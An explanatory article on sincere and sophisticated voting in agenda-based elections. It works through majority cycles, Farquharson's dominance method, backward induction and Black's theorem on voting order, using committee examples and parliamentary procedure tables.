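# Sophisticated voting in elections held by agenda, and how sincere voting fails in them

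## What is an election by agenda, and what counts as a sincere vote in it?

In an election by agenda, a group chooses one of several alternatives through a fixed series of yes-or-no votes, each decided by simple majority. Every vote rules out some of the alternatives until one remains. Practically all democratic parliaments choose among competing proposals this way, as Kleiner and Moldovanu note in *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees*, and so do many committees. The modern theory goes back to the economist Duncan Black, who wrote about committees in the 1940s, and to Robin Farquharson, whose *Theory of Voting* (1969) first analysed such votes as a game between the voters. Much of that theory compares sincere and sophisticated voting. A sincere voter backs the side they like better at the current step and ignores how later votes will go. A sophisticated voter foresees the later votes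 and picks the side that leads to the better final result. Sincere voters can end up with a worse result than if they had looked ahead.

A committee of three is considering a bill, and somebody has proposed an amendment. The committee can pass the original bill (*a*), pass the amended bill (*b*), or pass no bill (*c*), which leaves the existing law, or status quo, in force. These three possible results are the alternatives. The amendment itself is only a motion. Rasch (1995), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, points out that motions and alternatives need not coincide, because alternatives exclude one another, while an amendment can be adopted only together with a bill.

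### Majority preference

One alternative beats another if a majority of voters prefer it. The theory usually assumes an odd number of voters, none of them indifferent between any two alternatives, so one alternative in every pair beats the other. An alternative that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

A Condorcet winner can be the first choice of only a few voters. Miller (1988), in *Voting*, gives an example with five voters. Two rank the alternatives *a b c* from best to worst, one ranks them *b a c*, and two rank them *c b a*. Only one voter puts *b* first, yet *b* beats both *a* and *c*, each by three votes to two.

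Some groups have no Condorcet winner at all. Suppose the three members of the committee rank the alternatives as follows.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Middle | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| Worst | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Voter 1 wants the original bill (*a*) and would settle for the amended one (*b*). Voter 2 wants the amended bill and would rather have no bill (*c*) than the original. Voter 3 opposes the whole project and thinks the amendment makes it worse. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *a* to *b*, voters 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*, and voters 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*. So *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each time by two votes to one. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences run in a circle, which is called a majority cycle. Whichever alternative the committee adopts, two of its three members would have preferred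 the same other alternative.

Black found that cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the alternatives can be placed on a line so that each voter likes them less the further they lie from a favourite in either direction. Miller's five voters meet this condition if the line runs *a*, *b*, *c*, as it would if the amendment weakened the bill, making it a compromise between the full bill and no bill. When there are three alternatives, single-peaked voters never rank the middle one last. The committee with the cycle therefore fails the condition in any order, since each alternative is ranked last by some voter.

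Single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner. If voters are ordered by the position of their favourites, the winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle. The median voter prefers this favourite to anything on its left, and so does everyone whose own favourite lies further right. Together they make a majority. The same argument works for anything on its right. The guarantee depends heavily on there being a single line. Miller notes that when proposals differ along several dimensions at once, a Condorcet winner almost never exists.

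### The two standard agendas

In an amendment agenda, the committee puts the alternatives in an order and votes between the first two. The winner meets the third, the winner of that vote meets the fourth, and so on to the last. Each vote removes one alternative, so choosing among *m* alternatives takes *m* − 1 votes. With the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the committee first decides whether to amend the bill and then whether to pass the version that won.

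A voting tree is a diagram of an agenda. Each fork is a vote, the braces show which results are still possible, and each end point is a final result.

```
Amendment agenda, order a, b, c

                  {a, b, c}
                   a or b?
                 /         \
            {a, c}         {b, c}
            a or c?        b or c?
            /    \         /    \
           a      c       b      c
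```

In a successive agenda, the committee votes on the alternatives one at a time, accepting or rejecting each. The first to win a majority is adopted, and voting ends. If every alternative but the last fails, the last wins by default. Voting may end after one ballot, so only the first alternative is guaranteed a vote.

```
Successive agenda, order a, b, c

              {a, b, c}
               adopt a?
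              /        \
            yes         no
            /             \
           a             {b, c}
                        adopt b?
                        /      \
                      yes       no
                      /           \
                     b             c
```

The diagrams differ in where *c*, the status quo, appears. In the amendment agenda, *c* appears below both branches of the first vote, so that vote cannot eliminate it. In the successive agenda, each alternative has a single end point, and a majority for *a* in the first vote eliminates both *b* and *c*.

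The same agendas go by several names. In *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, Horan (2021) uses "Anglo-American" and "Euro-Latin" for what Farquharson called amendment and successive agendas. Black called the amendment agenda "ordinary committee procedure", and some authors call it an elimination procedure.

### Which parliaments use which

The usual source on which agendas parliaments use is a survey by the Norwegian political scientist Bjørn Erik Rasch. The 1995 version covered eighteen West European parliaments, of which fourteen used the successive agenda and four the amendment agenda. *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting* (Kleiner and Moldovanu, 2017) reproduces the longer list from 2000, grouping the parliaments by agenda and by the rule for the order of voting.

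| Order of voting | Successive agenda | Amendment agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Most extreme alternative first | Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, European Parliament | Finland |
| Some other rule | Belgium, Czech Republic, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovakia | Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |

The table lists Ireland, Denmark and Norway as using the successive agenda. They are exceptions to the common generalization, which Kleiner and Moldovanu themselves use, that English-speaking and Scandinavian countries use the amendment agenda and continental Europe uses the successive one.

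Voting on the most extreme proposal first is sometimes a custom and sometimes a written rule. It is an informal practice in the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament. The standing orders of the upper house, the Bundesrat, require members to vote first on the proposal farthest from the status quo. Parliaments also differ over when to vote on the status quo itself. The US Congress votes on it last, and Rasch found a fixed rule requiring this in eight of the eighteen parliaments in the 1995 survey. The presiding officer normally proposes the voting order, and in fourteen of the eighteen a majority on the floor could change it.

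The table may not be fully reliable, because Rasch relied mainly on country specialists and, outside Scandinavia, did not inspect voting practice closely. Rasch noted that a likely source of error is that many parliaments vote on a law article by article, which an observer can mistake for a successive agenda. In Norway, which Rasch knew in detail, departures from the successive agenda were extremely rare, but there is more doubt about other countries. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, argued that real agendas, notably in Congress, often do not fit the amendment pattern, and Horan sides with them against Rasch.

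Horan gives two examples of the departures. Suppose members of Congress offer two incompatible amendments to one bill. The chamber votes on the first amendment and takes up the second only if the first fails, as in a successive agenda. It then votes between the resulting bill and existing law, as at the end of an amendment agenda. The Swiss parliament begins with the two proposals that differ least and moves on to those that differ more, so the next proposal can depend on which one has just won, whereas a pure amendment agenda fixes the order in advance.

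Newer survey work has not replaced Rasch's on this point. Wegmann's *Parliamentary Voting Procedures in Comparison* reports first results from an expert survey of more than 100 countries, but its analysis centres on the rights that voting rules give to parliamentary minorities. Yang's *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) still refers readers to Rasch for which procedure each country uses. The table is best read as a record of each parliament's usual procedure around the turn of the century.

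### The sincere vote

In an amendment agenda, a sincere voter votes for whichever of the two paired alternatives they prefer. In a successive agenda, a sincere voter votes yes to the current alternative if they prefer it to every alternative still to come, and no otherwise.

In the committee with the majority cycle, sincere voting leads to different outcomes under the two agendas, even though the rankings and the order *a*, *b*, *c* are the same. Under the amendment agenda, voters 1 and 3 choose *a* over *b*, so the original bill goes forward. Voters 2 and 3 then choose *c* over *a*, and the committee ends with no bill. Under the successive agenda, *a* comes up first and fails by two votes to one, because it is the best remaining alternative only for voter 1. The committee then votes on *b*, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to *c*, so the amended bill passes.

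Voter 3's sincere first vote is for *a* under the amendment agenda and against *a* under the successive agenda.

The definitions need this care because voters rank single outcomes, while most votes in an agenda are between sets of possible outcomes. Only the last vote on any path through the tree is a choice between two single outcomes. Rasch describes the successive agenda as a string of comparisons between one alternative and an ever smaller set of others. At the first fork of the successive tree above, the choice is between *a* alone and the pair *b* and *c*. Voter 1 likes *a* better than both members of the pair, and voter 2 likes it less than both, so their votes are clear. Voter 3 ranks *c* first, *a* second and *b* last. A hopeful voter with this ranking would vote no and hold out for *c*, while a cautious one would vote yes to avoid *b*. Since the ranking alone doesn't determine which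 side voter 3 likes better, the definition specifies the hopeful reading, which compares the best outcome on each side.

The amendment agenda avoids this difficulty, even though its first vote is also between sets, *a* or *c* against *b* or *c*. Both sides contain *c*, so anyone who prefers *a* to *b* has reason to call the side with *a* better, whether hopeful or cautious. The same holds with more alternatives, because the two sides of any vote in an amendment agenda differ only in the pair now before the committee. One rule therefore covers both agendas. A sincere voter compares the best result on each side, and if those are the same, the next best, and so on.

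Some writers build sincere voting into the definition of the procedure and so never mention it. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) defines the winner under a successive agenda as the first alternative in the order that a majority prefers to all the alternatives after it. Yang does the same. Both definitions use only voters' rankings, not their ballots, and select the alternative that would win if everyone voted sincerely.

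Under the hopeful reading, a voter in a successive agenda can also sincerely vote down an alternative they like fairly well, as long as one they prefer is still to come. If voter 3 votes yes to *a* for fear of *b*, that vote is insincere, even though voter 3 prefers *a* to *b*. Whether the vote is wise depends on how the committee would choose between *b* and *c*, which a sincere voter does not consider.

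## How does a voter who looks ahead decide how to vote?

A voter who looks ahead works out how the later votes would go before choosing a side in the current one. In the successive agenda, voter 3 has to decide whether to accept *a* now or vote it down and hope for *c*. If *a* fails, the committee chooses between *b* and *c*, and voters 1 and 2 both prefer *b*. Voting down *a* would therefore lead to *b*, which voter 3 ranks last, so voter 3 does better to accept *a*.

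That case is easy because only one later vote matters and each voter has an obvious choice in it. In general the other voters are looking ahead too, so each voter's best choice depends on theirs. Farquharson solved this problem in *Theory of Voting* by listing every plan each voter could follow and striking out the inferior ones. A method published in 1978 reaches the same result much faster by working backward from the last votes.

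### Striking out inferior plans

The example is again the committee with the majority cycle, voting by amendment agenda in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. Voter 1 ranks the alternatives *a b c*, voter 2 ranks them *b c a*, and voter 3 ranks them *c a b*.

A plan specifies a voter's choice at every fork of the voting tree, including forks the committee may never reach. This tree has three forks (*a* or *b*, *a* or *c*, *b* or *c*), so each voter has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. One plan weakly dominates another if it never gives the voter a worse result, whatever the other voters do, and sometimes gives a better one. Farquharson's method removes every voter's weakly dominated plans, then repeats the process on the plans that remain, because a plan that was good only against the removed plans may now be dominated.

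These are voter 1's eight plans and what becomes of them.

| Vote between *a* and *b* | If *a* meets *c* | If *b* meets *c* | Fate of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | *b* | goes in round 2 |
| *b* | *a* | *b* | remains |
| *a* | *a* | *c* | goes in round 1 |
| *a* | *c* | *b* | goes in round 1 |
| *a* | *c* | *c* | goes in round 1 |
| *b* | *a* | *c* | goes in round 1 |
| *b* | *c* | *b* | goes in round 1 |
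| *b* | *c* | *c* | goes in round 1 |

The six plans eliminated in round 1 all include a vote for *c* in a final ballot, although voter 1 ranks *c* last. Changing only the middle vote of the plan *a*, *c*, *b* from *c* to *a* affects the result only if *a* meets *c* and the other two voters split. Voter 1 is then pivotal, meaning that voter 1's vote decides the ballot, and the changed plan makes *a* win instead of *c*. The same comparison rules out the other five plans.

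Neither of the two remaining plans dominates the other yet. Suppose the other two voters split between *a* and *b*, so that voter 1 decides the first ballot. If at least one of them would later support *a* against *c*, voter 1 should vote for *a*, which would then win. If both would support *c* against *a*, but at least one would support *b* against *c*, voter 1 should vote for *b*. Both cases are possible in round 1, which puts no limit on what the other voters may do.

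Voter 3 also has two plans remaining. Voter 3 prefers *c* in either final ballot, but the best first vote depends on whether *a* or *b* would be easier for *c* to defeat.

Voter 2 keeps only one plan. If *b* goes forward, the result is *b* or *c*, and if *a* goes forward, it is *a* or *c*. Voter 2 ranks *b* first, *c* second and *a* last, so even the worst result on *b*'s side is as good as the best on *a*'s side. Voter 2 should therefore vote for *b* regardless of what the others do. Farquharson proved the general condition for a voter to have a single undominated plan, which is that at every vote the worst result on one side must be at least as good as the best on the other. Brams and Fishburn (2002) restate the theorem in *Voting Procedures*, along with Farquharson's term for such a plan, "straightforward".

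Round 1 cuts the 512 possible combinations of plans to four. It also settles both final ballots: *c* will beat *a* with the votes of voters 2 and 3, and *b* will beat *c* with the votes of voters 1 and 2. In round 2, the first ballot is therefore effectively a choice between *c* and *b*.

Voter 1 prefers *b* to *c*. If voter 3 votes for *a*, voter 1 is pivotal and should vote for *b*. If voter 3 votes for *b*, voter 1's choice makes no difference. Voting for *b* therefore now dominates voting for *a*. Voter 3 prefers *c* to *b*, so for voter 3 a first vote for *a* dominates a first vote for *b*.

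| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | *a b c* | *b c a* | *c a b* |
| Vote if *a* meets *c* | *a* | *c* | *c* |
| Vote if *b* meets *c* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| First vote after round 1 | *a* or *b* | *b* | *a* or *b* |
| First vote after round 2 | *b* | *b* | *a* |

The amended bill (*b*) defeats the original (*a*) by two votes to one and then defeats the status quo (*c*) by the same margin. If everyone had voted sincerely, *a* would have advanced and lost to *c*, leaving no bill. Only voter 1 departs from sincere voting, and by voting against a first choice that cannot win, gets a second choice instead of a third.

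Farquharson called the plans that remain after the first round of elimination primarily admissible, those that remain after the second secondarily admissible, and those that remain at the end ultimately admissible, or sophisticated. His theorem, as Brams and Fishburn give it, is that when all voters have strict rankings and know one another's, each voter ends with exactly one sophisticated plan. But if *c* would win both final ballots, the first ballot would not affect the result, and a voter could be left with two sophisticated plans that differ only in that vote. The result would still be unique.

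Miller calls the method cumbersome even in the simplest cases and practically impossible with more than a few voters or alternatives. The difficulty comes from the number of plans. An amendment agenda with four alternatives has seven forks, so each voter has 128 plans and a committee of three has about two million combinations of plans. With five alternatives, each voter has 32,768 plans. Horan notes that Farquharson's own analysis of particular agendas did not go beyond three alternatives.

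### Working back from the last votes

The faster method, from McKelvey and Niemi's *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures* (1978), works directly on the voting tree without listing plans.

1. Find the forks where both branches lead to a single final result. These are the last votes.
2. At each one, determine which of the two results a majority prefers. This is the fork's sophisticated equivalent, the final result that it will lead to if everyone looks ahead.
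3. Replace the fork with its sophisticated equivalent. The tree is now shorter, and some earlier forks have become last votes.
4. Repeat until only one result remains.

For the committee, two replacements at the bottom of the tree leave a single vote.

```
               a or b?
             /         \
        a or c?       b or c?
       c, by 2-1     b, by 2-1

   With each last vote replaced by its result:

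               a or b?
             /         \
            c           b
              b, by 2-1
```

The first vote is nominally between *a* and *b*, but a win for *a* leads to *c*, so the voters are really choosing between *c* and *b*. Voters 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*, so they vote for *b*. Voter 3 votes for *a* to get *c*. Farquharson's method produced the same votes and the same result.

The two methods agree because working back through the tree also strikes out dominated plans, but in a particular order. Replacing the last votes with their results removes every plan that supports the worse alternative in a last vote. Once those plans are gone, any plan that supports the side with the worse sophisticated equivalent one vote earlier is also dominated, and so on up the tree. Farquharson's method instead removes all dominated plans in each round.

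The two orders could have led to different results, since in some games the order of striking out matters. *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance* (Østerdal, 2003) discusses the condition that prevents this, which Marx and Swinkels identified in the 1990s. The condition is that if a player's change of plan makes no difference to that player, it makes no difference to anyone else. An agenda meets it if every voter has a strict ranking, because a voter is then indifferent between two outcomes only if they are the same alternative, in which case everyone is indifferent.

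The order in which plans are struck out can still affect which ones remain. Hummel (2005), in *Iterative Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Binary Voting Agendas*, gives an example in which three voters all prefer *a* to *b* and vote one after another. One order first removes the plans in which voters 2 and 3 might vote for *b* after voter 1 votes for *b*. The remaining plans still allow them to vote for *b* if voter 1 votes for *a*. Voting for *a* is now riskier for voter 1, so the next step removes that choice. The group still chooses *a*.

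A voter can work backward through any kind of agenda. For example, Osborne's textbook chapter *Sequential pairwise voting* (2025) uses an irregular tree in which the members first vote on whether to drop *a*.

```
                 drop a?
               /         \
            yes           no
             |             |
         choose b?     choose c?
          /    \        /     \
        yes     no    yes      no
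         |      |      |        |
         b      c      c    choose a?
                             /    \
                           yes     no
                            |      |
                            a      b
```

Suppose the majority's preferences form the same cycle as before. The last vote on the right is between *a* and *b*, and *a* wins it. Voters who look ahead therefore treat the earlier vote, "choose *c*?", as a choice between *c* and *a*, which *c* wins. On the left, *b* defeats *c*. The opening vote is then between *b* on the left and *c* on the right, and since the majority prefers *b*, the members vote to drop *a* and end with *b*.

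### Why dominated votes have to go

With three or more voters, requiring an equilibrium rules out almost nothing. An equilibrium here is a combination of plans in which no voter could get a better result, from any fork onward, by changing only their own votes. Osborne shows that any alternative can be the result of such an equilibrium. If everyone votes to follow a path through the tree that ends at that alternative, each ballot is unanimous, and no voter acting alone can change its result.

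In the committee, all three members could vote for *a* over *b* and then for *a* over *c*. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer *c*, but if only one of them switched, *a* would still win by two to one. Even an alternative that every voter ranks last could win this way. These plans include votes that can never help the voter and would hurt a pivotal voter. Removing weakly dominated plans rules out such plans.

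One round of removing weakly dominated plans does not always lead to the sophisticated result. Suppose the committee is three times as large, with three voters holding each of the three rankings, and all nine vote sincerely. They choose *a* over *b* by six to three, and then *c* over *a* by six to three. No single voter can change the result of either ballot, so this is an equilibrium. For the reasons given in round 1, none of the plans is weakly dominated if the other voters might do anything. But sophisticated voters would choose *b*, not *c*.

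The second round excludes this equilibrium. Once it is clear that *c* would defeat *a*, the three voters who rank the alternatives *a b c* can see that their votes for *a* are in effect votes for *c*. Osborne defines sophisticated voting as an equilibrium in which no voter's plan is weakly dominated, either in the whole game or in any part of the tree that a vote can lead to. Taken literally, this definition does not exclude the nine-voter case, because it tests each plan against anything the other voters might do. The proof of Osborne's main lemma uses a stricter test, which replaces each last vote with its result before checking again for dominated votes, as McKelvey and Niemi's method does.

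That lemma also implies that when everyone looks ahead, the result is the one a single person would reach by moving through the tree alone, preferring *x* to *y* whenever a majority did. Horan likewise notes that individual rankings affect the result only through the majority's preferences between pairs. This is why the committee of three and the committee of nine get the same result from the same agenda.

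When the majority's preferences form a cycle, an imaginary person who held them could not pick a best alternative from all three at once. But each fork in an agenda offers only two continuations, each with one known result, so this person can always choose the better one. The cycle does make the result depend on the shape of the tree, so different agendas can give the committee different results.

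### A shortcut for the two standard agendas

A voter facing a successive or amendment agenda does not need to draw the tree. If the alternatives in voting order are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₖ, the voter starts from the end and builds a second list *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ, called the sophisticated sequence, with *s*ₖ = *x*ₖ. The rule for each earlier entry depends on the type of agenda.

- **Successive agenda:** *s*ⱼ is *x*ⱼ if *x*ⱼ beats *s*ⱼ₊₁, the next entry in the list. Otherwise *s*ⱼ repeats *s*ⱼ₊₁.
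- **Amendment agenda:** *s*ⱼ is *x*ⱼ if *x*ⱼ beats every later entry in the list. Otherwise *s*ⱼ repeats *s*ⱼ₊₁.

The first entry, *s*₁, is the alternative that sophisticated voters choose. Osborne derives the successive rule by working back from the last vote and credits the amendment rule to a 1984 article by the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast.

For the committee and the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the two rules work out as follows.

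| Alternative | Successive agenda | Amendment agenda |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | last, so the entry is *c* | last, so the entry is *c* |
| *b* | beats *c*, so the entry is *b* | beats *c*, so the entry is *b* |
| *a* | beats *b*, so the entry is *a* | beats *b* but loses to *c*, so the entry is *b* |
| Result | *a* | *b* |

The original bill wins under the successive agenda because voter 3 joins voter 1 in accepting *a*. The amended bill wins under the amendment agenda.

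The rules differ because winning a ballot has different consequences in the two agendas. In a successive agenda, a majority for *x*ⱼ ends the voting, so *x*ⱼ only has to be better than what would follow its rejection. In an amendment agenda, an alternative that wins one ballot must also win every later ballot, against each remaining alternative in turn, to be chosen.

We can prove the amendment rule one vote at a time. Suppose *x*₁ is voted on against *x*₂, and the list from *s*₂ onward is correct. If *x*₂ wins, the final result is *s*₂. If *x*₁ wins, the result depends on how *x*₁ compares with the entries from *s*₃ onward.

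If *x*₁ beats all of those entries, it will survive to the end if sent forward. The ballot is then between *x*₁ and *s*₂, and *x*₁ wins if it beats *s*₂. If *x*₁ loses to any of those entries, sending it forward leads to *s*₃, while the other side leads to *s*₂. Since *s*₂ is either *s*₃ itself or *x*₂, which beats *s*₃, the final result is *s*₂ in both cases. Thus *x*₁ is chosen exactly when it beats every later entry.

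A voter saves more work with four alternatives. Suppose someone proposes a compromise bill, *d*, and the committee takes it up first, so that the order is *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*. The members rank the other three as before, and *d* falls between them.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Second | *d* | *d* | *a* |
| Third | *b* | *c* | *d* |
| Worst | *c* | *a* | *b* |

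The compromise beats *b* with the votes of voters 1 and 3, and it beats *c* with the votes of voters 1 and 2. It loses to *a*, which voters 1 and 3 prefer.

Under the amendment agenda, the entries for *a*, *b* and *c* are *b*, *b* and *c*, as before. Since *d* beats both *b* and *c*, the committee chooses *d*. It doesn't matter that *a* beats *d*, because *a* is not in the list. If *a* won the first ballot, the committee would end up with *b*. Under the successive agenda, the entry after *d* is *a*, which beats *d*, so the committee rejects *d* and adopts *a*.

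On the first ballot of the amendment agenda, all three voters vote against whichever of *a* and *d* they prefer, and each is right to do so. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *a* but vote for *d*, because a win for *a* would lead to *b*. Voter 2 ranks *a* last but votes for it because he wants *b* to win.

### What the method assumes

*Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2010) states the usual assumption that voters are perfectly rational and their preferences are common knowledge. This means that everyone knows the preferences, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

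A voter has to assume less about the others when the agenda is short. In the committee's two-ballot agenda, voter 1 only has to know that *c* would defeat *a* and *b* would defeat *c*, which follows if the others never vote for the worse alternative in a final ballot. In the agenda with *d*, voter 2's first vote for *a* also relies on voter 1 looking ahead in the second ballot and voting for *b* over *a*. Each additional ballot adds another layer of reasoning about how others reason. A voter who is unsure of the others' preferences cannot be confident about the sophisticated equivalents and must weigh the possible results on each side.

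To look ahead, everyone must know which votes will follow and in what order. Suppose voter 1 supports *b* on the first ballot, and somebody then adds a proposal that beats *b*. The vote that seemed to be the last no longer is, and voter 1 has given up *a* for a result that will not happen.

The method needs an odd number of voters with strict rankings, because otherwise a tie can leave a fork without a single sophisticated equivalent. Hummel notes that in a choice between two alternatives, looking ahead gives a unique result only if more than half of all voters strictly prefer one of them.

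Farquharson's theorem also holds under decision rules other than simple majority, if they meet the conditions Brams and Fishburn list. For example, no one voter may dictate the outcome. The theorem does not extend to ballots among three or more options.

The difficulty is clearest when several candidates compete on a single ballot and the one with the most votes wins. Removing dominated votes then typically rules out only voting for one's least favorite candidate. Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2007), in *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, show that strategic voters can therefore elect a candidate who would lose to another head-to-head, because each voter expects the others not to change their votes. If voting instead takes place over several rounds, with one candidate eliminated in each, voters can reason backward from a final ballot between two candidates. The paper's proofs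 still need other arguments, because the usual method of repeatedly removing dominated plans doesn't work when a round has more than two candidates.

Moulin (1979), in *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes*, generalizes sophisticated voting to all voting procedures in which repeatedly removing dominated plans leads to a settled outcome. These include voting by binary choices, as in an agenda; voting by veto, in which members take turns ruling out alternatives; and the kingmaker procedure, in which one member names another who then decides alone. Moulin presents solvability by repeated removal as a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness, under which an honest vote is always a voter's best choice.

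Each voter chooses their own votes, and nobody can make a binding promise. In the committee's original two-ballot amendment agenda, looking ahead leads to *b*, but voters 1 and 3 both prefer *a*. They could get *a* if both voted for it over *b* and then over *c*. But in the final ballot, voter 3 could make *c*, their favourite, win by breaking the deal. Voter 1 knows this, so has no reason to rely on voter 3's promise.

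If voters could make binding promises, the agenda would lose its influence. Miller notes that when coalitions can form freely, the outcome depends on the majority's preferences and not on the voting procedure, because any majority can impose whatever it agrees on. A Condorcet winner would survive such bargaining, but no deal would be secure in the committee's cycle, because two members would always gain by agreeing on something else.

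## Which examples show sincere voting going wrong?

Sincere voting can go wrong in three ways. A voter has reason to regret a sincere vote if a different vote would have led to a result they preferred, with everyone else voting as they did. The group can adopt an alternative that every member likes less than another one on the agenda. The winner can also depend on the order in which the alternatives come up. These failures need not occur together. In the committee with the majority cycle, one voter has reason for regret, but no alternative is liked less than another by every member, since each is somebody's favourite.

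### One voter regrets a sincere vote

The three members of that committee rank the alternatives *a b c*, *b c a* and *c a b*. If they vote sincerely under an amendment agenda with the order *a*, *b*, *c*, then *a* defeats *b* and loses to *c*, which voter 1 ranks last. Voter 1's mistake was to vote for *a* on the first ballot, which helped eliminate *b*, the only alternative that could defeat *c*. Had voter 1 voted for *b*, it would have won both ballots, giving voter 1 a second choice instead of a last.

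The outcome would change from voter 3's first choice to their last, and voter 3 could not prevent this. Voters 1 and 2 are a majority in both ballots, and voter 2 has no reason to change sides because *b* is voter 2's favourite.

Neither voter 2 nor voter 3 could have done better by voting differently. Voter 3 gets their first choice. Voter 2 gets their second choice, the best possible for them because voters 1 and 3 outvote them in the first ballot, after which the only other possible result is *a*, voter 2's last choice.

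Voter 1's mistake in the amendment agenda is to advance a favourite that cannot win the next ballot. In the successive agenda, voter 3 instead makes the mistake of rejecting *a*, an acceptable result, to hold out for a favourite that cannot win later.

### Everyone prefers another alternative

In the committee of three, sincere voting leaves voter 1 worse off and voter 3 better off. With four alternatives, it can leave every voter worse off than they needed to be. Suppose three voters have these rankings and vote by amendment agenda in the order *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*.

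| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Second | *z* | *w* | *x* |
| Third | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Worst | *x* | *y* | *z* |

In the first ballot, voters 2 and 3 choose *x* over *w*. In the second, voters 1 and 3 choose *y* over *x*. In the last, voters 1 and 2 choose *z* over *y*. The group adopts *z*, although all three voters prefer *w*. They never vote between *w* and *z*, because *w* loses the first ballot and *z* enters only in the last.

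Each ballot has a different majority. The next table shows where each voter ranks the alternative that is ahead at each stage.

| Alternative ahead | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*, at the start | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| *x*, after the first ballot | 4th | 1st | 2nd |
| *y*, after the second ballot | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| *z*, after the last ballot | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |

Each ballot replaces the current alternative with one that two voters rank one place higher, while the third voter goes from their first choice to their last. Over the three ballots, each voter is in the majority twice and in the minority once, so each gains two places, loses three, and ends up one place lower than they started. All three are worse off, even though the majority voted for the alternative it preferred on every ballot.

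Either voter 2 or voter 3, acting alone, could have prevented this. If voter 2 had voted for *w* in the first ballot, *w* would have defeated both *y* and *z*, giving voter 2 a second choice instead of a third. Voter 3 could have done the same in the first ballot, but had a better opportunity in the second. By voting for *x* over *y*, voter 3 would have sent *x* to the last ballot, where voters 2 and 3 prefer it to *z*, and would have got a second choice instead of a last. Voter 1, who gets a second choice from the sincere votes, could not have done better.

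If all three voters look ahead, *x* wins, and only voter 3 votes differently than under sincere voting. In the second ballot, a win for *y* would lead to *z* winning in the end, so the voters are in effect choosing between *x* and *z*, and voter 3 switches to *x*. In the first ballot, whichever of *w* and *x* wins would also win in the end, so the voters can vote for the one they prefer, and voters 2 and 3 choose *x*.

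When voters look ahead, the group therefore chooses *x*, which voter 1 ranks last, rather than *w*, which everyone prefers to *z*. But no other alternative is better than *x* for all three voters, since *x* is voter 2's favourite. Voters who look ahead can still choose *z*, as they do under a successive agenda with the order reversed.

### Why it helps to come last

*z* wins although it beats only *y* among the other three alternatives. Both *w* and *x* would have defeated it, but sincere voters had eliminated them before the vote between *y* and *z*.

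In an amendment agenda with *m* alternatives, each of the first two must win *m* − 1 pairwise votes to be chosen, the third must win *m* − 2, and the last only one. Under sincere voting, an alternative in the first pair therefore wins only if it is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other alternative. The last alternative can lose to almost all the others and still win, as long as it beats the one that survived the earlier votes. Sincere voters make this easier because they choose the survivor without considering how it will do against later alternatives.

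Duncan Black wrote that "the later any motion enters the voting, the greater its chance of adoption". Niemi and Gretlein (1985) turned this remark into a formal theorem in *A precise restatement and extension of Black's theorem on voting orders*.

A later place can't hurt an alternative in an amendment agenda. Suppose *x* wins, and the chair then moves it one place later, behind *y*. Because *x* won from its old place, it beats the survivor of the earlier ballots, *y*, and everything after *y*. In the new order, *y* meets the survivor first. Whichever of them wins, *x* beats it and then beats the remaining alternatives, so *x* still wins. Moving an alternative later can only help it, because it may avoid a ballot it would have lost.

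In *An extension of Black's theorem on voting orders to the successive procedure*, Niemi and Rasch (1987) showed that Black's theorem also holds for successive agendas, if one looks at individual rankings instead of the majority's preferences between pairs. In a successive agenda, sincere voters support an alternative only if they prefer it to everything still to come, so moving it later leaves fewer alternatives for it to outrank. The alternative that now comes just before it cannot win, because a majority prefers the one that was moved.

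When the members of the committee with the cycle vote sincerely by amendment agenda, the alternative that comes last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result. The order *a*, *b*, *c* leads to *c*; the order *b*, *c*, *a* leads to *a*; and the order *c*, *a*, *b* leads to *b*.

Miller has a larger example, with nineteen voters and four alternatives.

| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters | 9 voters |
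|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *a* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| Second | *b* | *a* | *d* | *d* |
| Third | *d* | *d* | *a* | *a* |
| Worst | *c* | *c* | *c* | *b* |

Nine voters rank *c* first, more than rank any other alternative first, but the other ten rank it last, so it loses to each of the others by 10 to 9. The others form a cycle, in which *a* beats *b* by 13 to 6, *b* beats *d* by 10 to 9, and *d* beats *a* by 11 to 8. Under an amendment agenda, sincere voters elect whichever of *a*, *b* and *d* comes last among the three, wherever *c* is in the order. Miller gives the same rule for the successive agenda, but it fails under the hopeful reading of a sincere vote. With the order *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, the rule picks *d*, but ten voters prefer *b* to both *d* and *c*, so *b* wins once *a* has failed, and *d* never comes up.

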